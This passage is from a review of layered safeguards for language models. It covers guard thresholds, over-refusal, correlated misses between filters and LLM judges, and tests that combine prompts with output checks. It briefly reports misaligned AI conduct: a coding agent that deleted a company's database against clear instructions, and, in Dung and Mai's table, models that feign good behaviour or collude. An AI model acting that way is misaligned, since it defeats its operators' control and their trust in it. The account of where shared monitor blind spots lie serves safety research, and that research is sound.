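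*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example from XSTest, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The paper's guard wrongly flagged only 4 percent of such prompts. Better guards can therefore reduce false refusals, but each still has a threshold or some other setting beyond which missing fewer harmful prompts means refusing more harmless ones.

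An easy test can hide the trade-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gradually loosened an input filter's threshold. The share of harmful prompts that got an answer stayed low on AdvBench, a widely used test set, but rose substantially on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A company that tested only on AdvBench might conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

*TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard adapted to Taiwanese usage, reports from its developers' own deployments that false alarms can substantially worsen the user's experience and increase maintenance costs. *MAM-AI* (2026) used a hallucination detector to check the answers of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The detector caught almost all hallucinations, but 43 to 64 percent of its alarms were wrong, often because it treated a refusal or an incomplete answer as a hallucination.

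### The "no free lunch" hypothesis

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, turn the second premise into a general claim. Let y be the model's answer and y' what remains of it after the guardrail has acted. The guardrail's decision π(y') is 1 if it accepts the text and 0 if it rejects it. The paper defines three quantities:

- **Residual risk** is P(π(y') = 1 | y' is harmful), the probability that harmful text gets through.
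- **Utility impact** is E[U(y) − U(y')], the average loss of usefulness, where U is a score that suits the application.
- **Usability loss** combines P(π(y') = 0 | y' is safe), the probability that the guardrail rejects safe text, with the average delay it adds.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that any attempt to minimise residual risk will necessarily reduce utility or usability, especially under attack or with ambiguous inputs. They support this with experiments but do not prove it.

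The study compared 22 set-ups. Ten were dedicated guardrails, including Llama Guard and services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The other twelve used four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large), each tested with a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Five test sets contained attacks and five contained legitimate requests, some of which looked harmful.

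The paper reports F1 scores. If a test set contains only one kind of text, a score of F1 means that the guardrail judged a share F1/(2 − F1) of it correctly. On that assumption, the results for Gemini on one set of attacks (WildJailbreak) and one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests (PHTest) were:

| Prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Attacks missed | Harmless requests rejected | Average time |
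|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 36% | 7% | 0.5 s |
| Detailed | 24% | 8% | 0.5 s |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 19% | 30% | 1.9 s |

The detailed prompt reduced misses by 12 points and raised false refusals by only one. Moving from that prompt to reasoning reduced misses by another 5 points but raised false refusals by 22. For Mistral Large, the same change made both kinds of error more common on these two sets. At the other extreme, Microsoft's Azure service had a perfect score on PHTest but only 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful requests, presumably because it flagged almost nothing in either.

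The paper's own data show that the hypothesis does not always hold. Enkrypt AI's guardrail scored higher than Guardrails AI on all ten test sets and was about seven times as fast, so a company that switched to it from Guardrails AI would reduce both kinds of error and the delay. Kuamr and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI and had an interest in that result, but *HalluPeer* reports a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

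The experiments also never vary the threshold of a single guardrail, which would be the most direct test. The definitions concern finished answers, but the prompts in the appendix are for judging users' requests.

The argument for more than one safeguard needs only the weaker claim that once a company has chosen and tuned the best guard available at the time, it can reduce misses further only by accepting more false refusals. Wu and colleagues found few guards that balanced the two errors well. Llama Guard 2 blocked far too much safe text, while Llama Guard 4 mostly erred by letting unsafe text through. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), the two guards with the fewest errors on unsafe queries raised the most false alarms on safe ones.

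### Where all three risks would be visible

Checking a finished letter can catch an insult, and comparing the letter with the applicant's CV can catch an invented licence, but neither check can show that the shortlist was unfair. The same problem arises wherever a model makes many small decisions, because unfairness may be visible only when those decisions are compared.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models assign a priority from 1 to 5 to emergency calls. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of scenarios that varied the religious appearance, gender or race of a person involved, and ran every version 30 times in each of two languages, for 19,800 decisions. They measured bias as the difference in average priority between the two versions of a pair. The difference was close to zero in six pairs, all describing violence in progress. It was larger where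 the call contained no clear threat. A supervisor could defend a 3 as easily as a 4 for those calls, so someone who reviewed the decisions one by one would probably approve both.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that demographic details can shift a model's internal representation of a user's competence, even when behavioural tests show little effect. Such a shift is a warning sign rather than a harm, and looking inside the model for it wouldn't help anyone notice a false qualification in a summary.

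Screening the training data can also miss unsafe content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), four training data filters passed 257,210 sentences. Three guard models each judged between 1.5 and 4.2 percent of these sentences unsafe. Many of these judgments concerned privacy, intellectual property or politics, which the filters didn't cover, and some may have been wrong.

The third premise is about detecting harm in time to prevent it. A complete log of answers, source documents and applicants' details could reveal all three risks in one place, but too late for many applicants. The premise also applies only to safeguards that work by detection. Post-training and a system prompt don't, so the case against relying on either alone is that it still allows some harm.

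### Small rates and large numbers

The expected number of harmful answers that reach users is a simple product:

Harmful answers delivered = answers × share that are harmful × miss rate

OpenAI has more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them gets ten answers a week and one answer in 100,000 is insulting, users receive 100,000 insults a week, and a filter that catches 95 percent still lets 5,000 through. A recruiting company that sends 5,000 letters a year with the same rate of insults would expect one every 20 years without the filter and one every 400 years with it.

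The fourth premise is therefore true for a large provider and irrelevant to many small deployers. Even for a large provider, though, scale doesn't change the balance between the harm a second filter prevents and the answers it wrongly blocks, because both grow in proportion to the number of users. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of answers would withhold 10 million a week.

A large provider can spread the fixed cost of developing a safeguard over far more answers than a small one can. Its errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. If many employers rent the same biased model, an applicant may face the same disadvantage at each of them.

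### When one safeguard may be enough

Natanzi and Tang recommend deterministic controls, meaning ordinary software that always applies the same rule, wherever a property can be expressed outside the model, such as a required data format or a list of permitted sources. They describe prompts and model training as statistical controls. Their survey is mainly about attacks, but the distinction also applies when there is no attacker. If a program accepts only "shortlist", "reject" or "refer to a colleague" as a recommendation, a second check on the wording would add nothing unless the program has a bug.

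The exception covers only what the rule states. A correctly formatted letter can still contain an insult, and a summary can misreport a permitted source. Sometimes a company can redesign the task so that an exact rule covers more of it. For example, the recruiting company could ask applicants to tick their licences on a form and have ordinary software copy the list into the summary. The model could not then invent a licence in that list, though it might still invent one elsewhere in the text.

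Low stakes are another reason to stop at one safeguard. Someone who asks for ten names for a staff newsletter can ignore a bad one. Natanzi and Tang rank deployments by risk and give a public chatbot without access to other tools only medium priority, because it can do little outside the conversation. They still list four controls to introduce first. Deployers should also ask who bears the risk, since a rude rejection letter may seem minor to the company but not to the applicant. Where a recruiter compares every summary with the CV, the risk is low partly because the recruiter acts as a second safeguard.

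The objection from better models is harder to answer. Suppose a first filter misses 5 percent of harmful answers. A second one would catch 80 percent of what remains, but would also block 1 percent of harmless answers. For 100,000 answers from an older and a better model, the result would be:

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers produced | 1,000 | 100 |
| Missed by the first filter | 50 | 5 |
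| Caught by the second filter | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless answers blocked by the second filter | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Harmless answers blocked per harmful one caught | 25 | 250 |

If the company considers one harmful answer as bad as 100 needless refusals, the second filter is worth having with the older model but not with the better one.

Even a first filter may add little to a model that already behaves well. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the guardrail or the model produced the refusals in tests with harmful requests. Depending on the set-up, the guardrail had produced none, 41 to 45 percent or 99 percent of the refusals credited to it, and the model had produced the rest. In one comparison, two guardrails looked similarly safe, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100, but the first had produced 99 of its 100 refusals and the second none of its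 91. A company should therefore test its model without the filter before deciding how much the filter adds.

This objection is strongest for toxicity, which has become rare in answers to ordinary requests, at least in the models tested so far. It is weaker for hallucination, because even the model with the best net score on AA-Omniscience gets about 12 percent of the test's hard questions wrong. A generally better model is also not necessarily less biased, since some newer models have favoured a different group instead.

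The argument shows that one learned safeguard will miss some errors, and that this matters where errors are serious and common enough, but not that a second safeguard would catch what the first misses. If the recruiting company ran the same filter twice on every letter, with the same threshold, the second run would pass the same insults as the first.

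## The argument for layers and whether their errors are independent

A second safeguard helps only if it catches some of what the first misses, so the case for combining safeguards depends on how much their errors overlap. Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before large language models existed. They use the term "defence in depth" for a design with several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses.

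### From reactors to Swiss cheese

The term "defence in depth" is a military metaphor. *Defense in depth*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the term's use in nuclear safety to the Manhattan Project, when the people in charge of the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, feared a catastrophic release of radiation. They set up several "lines of defense", including sealed fuel rods, trained operators and emergency crews. According to the NRC (2016), a 1957 government report argued that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed.

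The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later distinguished five levels of defence. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, dates their first description to 1988, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists them:

1. Prevent deviations from normal operation.
2. Detect and control deviations.
3. Use built-in safety systems to prevent damage to the core.
4. Limit the consequences of an accident.
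5. Limit the harm from radiation.

Each level is there in case the ones before it fail. Most safeguards for language models belong to the first two levels, since training and prompts are meant to prevent harmful answers and post-hoc checks are meant to detect them. The recruiting company could add something like the last two by letting a rejected applicant ask for a person to read her application again.

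The best-known model of layered safeguards is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason (2000) set out in *Human error*. *Good and bad reasons* (2020) recounts that he had developed it over about ten years, partly under the influence of John Wreathall. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a nurse's mistake, and others are latent failures, such as a flawed design or a poor management decision.

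In the version described in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. The safeguards' errors would be independent if the holes in each slice opened and closed separately from those in the others. But Reason's own article gives grounds to doubt this. Mishaps tend to recur in patterns, he writes, because the same circumstances can lead different people into similar errors. A latent failure can also make a hole in several slices at once. If the recruiting company defines "insult" to cover only swear words, and uses that definition in both the system prompt and the instructions for its LLM judge, neither set of instructions covers the word "lazy".

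### Three layers for a language model

Ayyamperumal and Ge apply the idea to language models in a three-layer scheme. The gatekeeper layer contains the system prompt and software that inspects or rewrites incoming requests. The knowledge anchor layer gives the model facts to rely on, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The parametric layer is the model's weights, which developers change through training.

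These are some of the measures they list:

| | Gatekeeper | Knowledge anchor | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Check whether repeated answers agree | Supply facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts | Fine-tune with unfamiliar examples |
| Bias | Add examples that offset the bias; check the answer for bias | Retrieve documents that offset the bias | Fine-tune on synthetic data that restores the balance |
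| Unreliable answers | Add examples of good answers | Accept only passages that closely match the request | Fine-tune for the task |

The table has no separate row for toxicity. A courtesy rule would belong to the gatekeeper layer and post-training to the parametric layer, but retrieved facts would do little to make a letter polite.

The scheme is useful as a list of places to intervene, but it includes no measurements of how well the layers work together, and it sorts the safeguards loosely. A check on the finished answer is in the same layer as the system prompt, although the two work in very different ways. Instruction tuning also appears under the gatekeeper layer, although it changes the model's weights. Two safeguards from different layers may therefore share more weaknesses than two from the same layer.

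Nuclear engineers draw a similar distinction. According to slides from the IAEA, independence between levels of defence doesn't replace independence between the backups within one level. Two LLM judges that read the same finished letter are backups within one level, like a pump and its spare.

### How much a second layer adds

The joint miss rate J is the share of harmful outputs that every layer lets through. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful outputs and their errors are independent, J is p₁p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

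J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability that the other misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which takes the difference between J and its value under independence, J − p₁p₂, and divides it by the product of the two misses' standard deviations. An event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

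Both layers can't miss more than the better one misses alone, so J is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. This limits the correlation:

ρ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of insulting letters and an LLM judge misses 5 percent. For 1,000 insulting letters, the results would be:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.69 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 5 | 31 | 50 |
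| Classifier's 100 misses that the judge catches | 95 | 69 | 50 |
| Judge's 50 misses that the classifier catches | 45 | 19 | 0 |

At the maximum, a company that already has the classifier can still halve its misses by adding the judge. A company that already has the judge gains nothing from the classifier, because the classifier misses everything the judge misses. If c is the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer catches, then:

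J = p₁(1 − c)

A second layer therefore reduces misses whenever c is above zero, even if the errors are strongly correlated. But it also adds false refusals, so it may not be worth having.

Assuming independence is most misleading when both layers are good. If each layer misses 1 percent of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 harmful output in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both will miss about 41 in 10,000. The second layer would then catch about 59 percent of the first layer's misses instead of 99 percent.

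Every check that reads one letter at a time has a miss rate of 1 for the unfair shortlist, so their joint miss rate is also 1, however many the company adds.

### Why unrelated layers can miss the same cases

Two filters can have correlated errors even if their developers used different data and never met, because some cases can be hard for both.

Suppose 90 percent of insulting letters are openly rude and 10 percent are politely demeaning. Each of two filters misses 2 percent of the rude letters and 82 percent of the polite ones, which comes to 10 percent overall. Within each group, their errors are independent. Their joint miss rate is:

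J = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068

Each of the two layers misses 10 percent of cases, and both miss 6.8 percent, rather than the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.64, and nearly all the cases both miss are polite letters.

Layers that work in different ways may find different cases hard. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions that an AI agent, a system that uses software tools on someone's behalf, should not carry out:

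| | Missed alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge still caught about half of what the first judge missed. The rule layer was less accurate than either judge, but it caught almost nine-tenths of what the layer it was paired with missed. A company that chose its second layer by accuracy alone would have picked the second judge, even though the rule layer was more useful in that role.

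The result for the rule layer rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang stresses that the study did not establish independence. The study also tested agent actions rather than letters or summaries, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. A word list and a judge might share more misses on insulting letters, because politely worded contempt contains no listed word and is also harder for a judge to recognise.

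### How often language models err together

Several researchers have measured how strongly the errors of different language models correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open models could tell true claims from false ones, using small classifiers that read each model's verdict from its hidden states. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 commercial and open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

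| | Mean correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Kohli, three sets of short texts | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, models from the same family | 0.36 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, models from different families | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder test | 0.38 |

The value of 0.4 in the example above is therefore realistic for two language models, though none of these studies tested filters for toxicity or bias. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.49 to 0.71, for 13 LLM judges. These are correlations between the judges' scores rather than their errors, and good judges ought to give similar scores.

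Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. If k judges have a mean correlation of ρ, their majority vote carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n, the equivalent number of independent judges, is about 2.2. Adding more such judges could never raise n above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

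Some of those shared errors may be defensible. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a judge that sided with a large minority counted as wrong. Effective votes also apply to majority voting, while a safety system can block an answer as soon as one judge flags it. At least one of the nine judges was right on about 95 percent of the items, compared with 72 percent for the best single judge. Blocking at the first flag would take advantage of that, but it would also accumulate false alarms from all the judges.

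Using a second model from another company helps only a little. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from different families had a clearly lower correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. This is because much of the joint miss rate comes from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends on the models' accuracy rather than on how different they are. In the same study, using hidden-state classifiers instead of the models' ordinary answers reduced the joint rate from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Almost all of this improvement came from p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent.

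### When models give the same wrong answer

A company that treats agreement between models as a sign of truth can be misled when the models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

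Tan and colleagues found that Llama repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen's constant errors, but they counted all of those errors, including ones on questions that Llama answered correctly. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so both findings can be true. A second model can expose many errors by disagreeing with the first and still offer little protection on questions that are hard for both.

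Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20 percent doesn't measure unfair rejection. But it suggests that when one model underrates an applicant, other employers' models may not correct the mistake.

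### Three or more layers

With more than two layers, correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. Suppose there are four equally common types of insult and three layers, A, B and C:

| | Layers that miss it, system 1 | Layers that miss it, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| Type 2 | A | A and C |
| Type 3 | B | B and C |
| Type 4 | C | None |

In both systems, each layer misses half of the insults, and a quarter get past both layers in any pair, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet a quarter of the insults get past all three layers in system 1, while none do in system 2.

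Real models look more like system 1. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of them. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.1 percent. The measured rate is based on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of those, since a wrong key makes every correct model appear to fail. But Chen also found a similar excess on programming tasks.

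A company therefore has to measure its layers' joint miss rate directly. Its normal logs won't show joint misses, because no layer flags them. It needs a set of outputs that people have judged harmful, and it must run every layer on all of them, including those that an earlier layer blocked. Even if two layers together miss none of 100 insulting letters, their joint miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

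Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some joint misses without human labels. The tester gives two models a pair of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "The CV mentions a forklift licence" and "The CV does not mention a forklift licence". If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. The method gives only a minimum count of joint misses, because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

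### Shared causes of failure in training

Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether methods for making models safe would fail for the same reasons. In their example, each of ten methods has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the methods add no protection.

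They then compare seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Their concern is catastrophic harm from very capable AI, but several of the methods also shape how today's chatbots behave. The table shows five of the seven methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and in RLAIF another AI rates them. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's hidden states.

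| Could this condition make the method fail? | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
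| Narrow further training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training need few extra resources and fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so they complement each other much better. The remaining two methods are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn from. Dung and Mai consider both promising but resource-intensive. Their case for iterated amplification is shaky, because they list it in their table as not prone to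 feigned good behaviour or collusion but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

The condition about judging answers is probably the most relevant to the recruiting assistant. If human raters can't tell that a fluent claim is false, RLHF may reward it, and an AI rater or an LLM judge may well accept it for the same reason. A groundedness check against the CV avoids part of this problem.

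Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measurements. Two methods that share a weakness don't necessarily fail on the same answers, so the table can't be used to estimate ρ. The table also omits monitoring of finished outputs. Dung and Mai consider such measures promising additions because they differ so much from the methods in the table.

### Is a safety prompt a layer of its own?

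Ayyamperumal and Ge count two layers in a post-trained model with a system prompt, while Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, counts only one. Baracaldo compares a language model to a donut, whose hole stands for random errors, unreliable obedience to instructions and vulnerability to attack. Further training can shrink the hole, but a safety prompt doesn't close it, and either way the donut is still a single slice in the Swiss cheese model. Baracaldo calls prompt rules "Pretty Please" enforcement because the model may or may not comply. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

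Baracaldo's advice is hard to dispute where ordinary software can enforce a rule exactly, as with access to a database. But for vague aims such as preventing hateful speech, Baracaldo accepts trained filters, in some cases combined with a list of forbidden words. Trained filters offer no guarantee either, so the lack of one is not enough to rule out a prompt as a safeguard.

One reason to count the model and its prompt as a single layer is that they can easily fail together. The prompt works only through the model's weights, so a text that the model misreads can defeat both its training and its instructions. A separate program that checks the finished answer may read the same text correctly. Baracaldo therefore advises against using a model to guard itself.

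Yet a prompt can add protection even if it doesn't count as a layer. Baracaldo grants that a prompt may help guide a model, and the large effect Zheng and colleagues measured for Orca-2 supports this. Removing such a prompt because it isn't a true layer would make a product more dangerous.

How much a prompt adds to a post-hoc check depends on which harmful answers it prevents. Suppose the assistant writes 100 insulting letters, 90 rude and 10 politely demeaning, and a check misses 2 percent of the rude ones and 82 percent of the polite ones, as in the earlier example. The company then adds a rule to the system prompt that prevents 80 percent of the rude letters but none of the polite ones:

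| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rude letters written | 90 | 18 |
| Polite insults written | 10 | 10 |
| Rude letters sent | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Polite insults sent | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| All insulting letters sent | 10.0 | 8.6 |

The rule prevents 72 percent of the insults the assistant would have written, but applicants receive only 14 percent fewer, because the check would have caught most of the prevented insults anyway. A different rule that prevented 80 percent of the polite insults and none of the rude ones would reduce the number written by 8 percent, but applicants would receive about 66 percent fewer.

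## Tests of rules and checks together, and their costs

To measure how much a rule and a check add to each other, researchers have to run the same requests with neither, each alone, and both. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports such a test for hallucination on three older OpenAI models.

### An instruction and a gate on fifty questions

The main test had 50 questions, ten for each of five kinds of evidence:

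- a text that contains the answer
- no text, or a text without the answer
- two sources that contradict each other
- a text on the right topic that lacks the answer
- no available answer, and a prompt that demands a confident one

The model should answer the first ten questions and abstain on the other forty. Each model took the test under four conditions. The baseline had no safeguard. In the second condition, the system prompt told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. In the third, a separate program, the gate, decided whether to release the answer. The fourth used both the prompt and the gate, and withheld an answer if either the model abstained or the gate blocked it.

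The gate computes a "support deficit" from three values between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

To compute A, the gate runs the same question through the model three times and takes the share of answers that agree with the majority. For P, it rephrases the question and measures how much the wording of the new answer overlaps with the old one. C is the share of the answer's content words that also occur in the supplied text, or 0 if there is no text. The gate blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55, which happens when the three values average less than 0.45.

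This works badly when sources conflict. Suppose an applicant's CV gives 2027 as the expiry date of her forklift licence, but her application form gives 2024. The assistant should point out the contradiction. If it picks 2027 every time, A is 1, P is probably high, and C is also high because the answer repeats words from the CV. On the questions with conflicting sources, Hintsanen reports values of at least 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. Even an answer with the lowest value on all three would have a deficit of 0.54 and pass.

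These are the shares of the 50 questions on which each model hallucinated:

| | Baseline | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither safeguard was sufficient alone and that the two complement each other. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the instruction alone removed every hallucination and left nothing for the gate to catch. The instruction also made both models decline one of the ten answerable questions. The gate alone declined none of them, but the combination kept the instruction's refusal because either safeguard can withhold an answer.

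Only GPT-3.5-turbo gained from the combination, and its improvement from 6 to 4 percent is a difference of one question. A program that always abstained would respond correctly to 80 percent of the questions, the same share as GPT-4o-mini with the gate alone and more than GPT-3.5-turbo with the gate alone (76 percent).

A second test seems to support the gate more strongly. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of factual questions, supplied no text with them and counted every answer as a hallucination. With the instruction alone, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions. With the gate, either alone or combined with the instruction, it abstained on all 100. An outside check can therefore make up for a model that follows instructions poorly.

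But the test included no question that the model should have answered, so a one-line program that blocked every answer without a source text would have had a perfect score. Without a source text, C is 0, and the gate blocks every answer unless A and P add up to at least 1.35. Two correct answers in different words could easily fall short of that.

In the same test, GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions with the instruction alone, but on 98 with both safeguards. Adding the gate could not have let more answers through if both conditions had used the same answers, so the difference probably comes from random variation between runs. That variation could also explain the single question that GPT-3.5-turbo gained.

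Hintsanen presents the experiment as a proof of concept and lists results that would count against it. One would be finding, in a larger replication, that the combination does no better than the instruction alone. Two of the three models already show that pattern.

### Rules and a review for software diagrams

In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (October 2026) added a review to a set of rules on a more complicated task, in which models turned written requirements into class diagrams. The diagrams show the kinds of object in a program, their attributes and the relationships between them. For a university's software, the classes might include students and courses, with enrolment as a relationship. A model hallucinates if it draws a class or relationship that the requirements don't support.

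The researchers first sorted errors from earlier runs by where they arose. The model could misread the requirements, reason badly about them, or write diagram code that didn't match its own reasoning. They then compared three conditions on 13 cases:

1. The baseline prompt only told the model that it was a helpful assistant that creates class diagrams.
2. The second prompt added rules against misreading and bad reasoning. For example, the model had to justify each class with a quotation from the requirements.
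3. The third condition took the diagrams from the second and had the model review them for mismatches between its reasoning and the code.

The score is an F1 that combines how much of an expert's diagram the model reproduced with how much of its own diagram was correct:

| | Baseline | Rules | Rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
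| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The rules alone raised the pooled score by 4.0 points over the baseline, and the rules and review together raised it by 3.5. The review started from the finished diagrams of the rules-only condition, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the review. It did more harm than good for two of the three models. The relationship score fell most in the smaller of these two, from 74.3 to 71.4, but rose from 73.9 to 76.9 in Qwen3-8B.

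These results don't show that rules work better than checks, because the rules and the review targeted different errors and no condition used the review without the rules. The review also compared the code with the model's reasoning rather than with the requirements. If the reasoning included an invented class that the code left out, a successful review would add it to the code. Rahmanian and colleagues make a similar point about flawed reasoning and warn against attributing the result to timing.

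The review may also have had little to correct. Mismatches between reasoning and code made up 48 percent of the errors in 60 runs of DeepSeek-R1, the model the researchers used to develop their categories, but only 6 percent in 20 runs of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is unclear how common they were in the three models in the table. With 13 cases, a few diagrams can noticeably change an average. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the six improvements over the baseline remained statistically significant.

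### A pipeline tested in parts

Products often combine more than two safeguards. Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, describe Wildflare GuardRail, a pipeline with four modules:

| Module | What it does | Result in its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Detector | Rejects unsafe requests; looks for hallucinations in answers and explains them | 78% accuracy on hallucinations |
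| Grounding | Adds relevant passages from a database to the request | Usually retrieved the right record |
| Customizer | Edits answers with ordinary software, for example to warn of dangerous links | Found all links, in 1.06 seconds per query |
| Repairer | Rewrites an answer, using the detector's explanation | Fixed 80.7% of hallucinated answers |

The modules pass information to one another. In one example, an answer gives 1988 as the year the Rolling Stones formed, but the supplied text gives 1962. The detector outputs an explanation of the contradiction, which the Repairer receives together with the question, the text and the faulty answer.

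The Customizer shows the advantage of ordinary software for an exact task. The language models that Han and colleagues tried on the same links took 9 to 35 seconds, and none found every link. However, the paper's headline accuracy of 100 percent refers only to finding links. The Customizer correctly judged whether links were safe in 83 percent of cases.

The study has no test of the whole pipeline, so its overall error rate is unknown. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and the detector is right about 78 percent of both faulty and sound answers. It finds 78 hallucinations, and the Repairer fixes 63 of them, which leaves 37. But the detector also sends the Repairer 198 sound answers, labelled in the prompt as containing a hallucination. If the Repairer spoiled 32 percent of those, it would create as many errors as it removed. Han and colleagues tested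 the Repairer on hallucinated answers but report no result for sound ones.

A system with four modules doesn't necessarily cover four kinds of harm, either. In the workflow the paper describes, the detector checks finished answers only for hallucinations, on the grounds that established models are unlikely to produce toxic text. A letter that calls an applicant lazy would probably pass through the pipeline unchanged.

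### Training the check into the model

Instead of surrounding a model with checks, developers can train it to check itself. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, developed a method called VeriFY for short factual questions. They build each training example in five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
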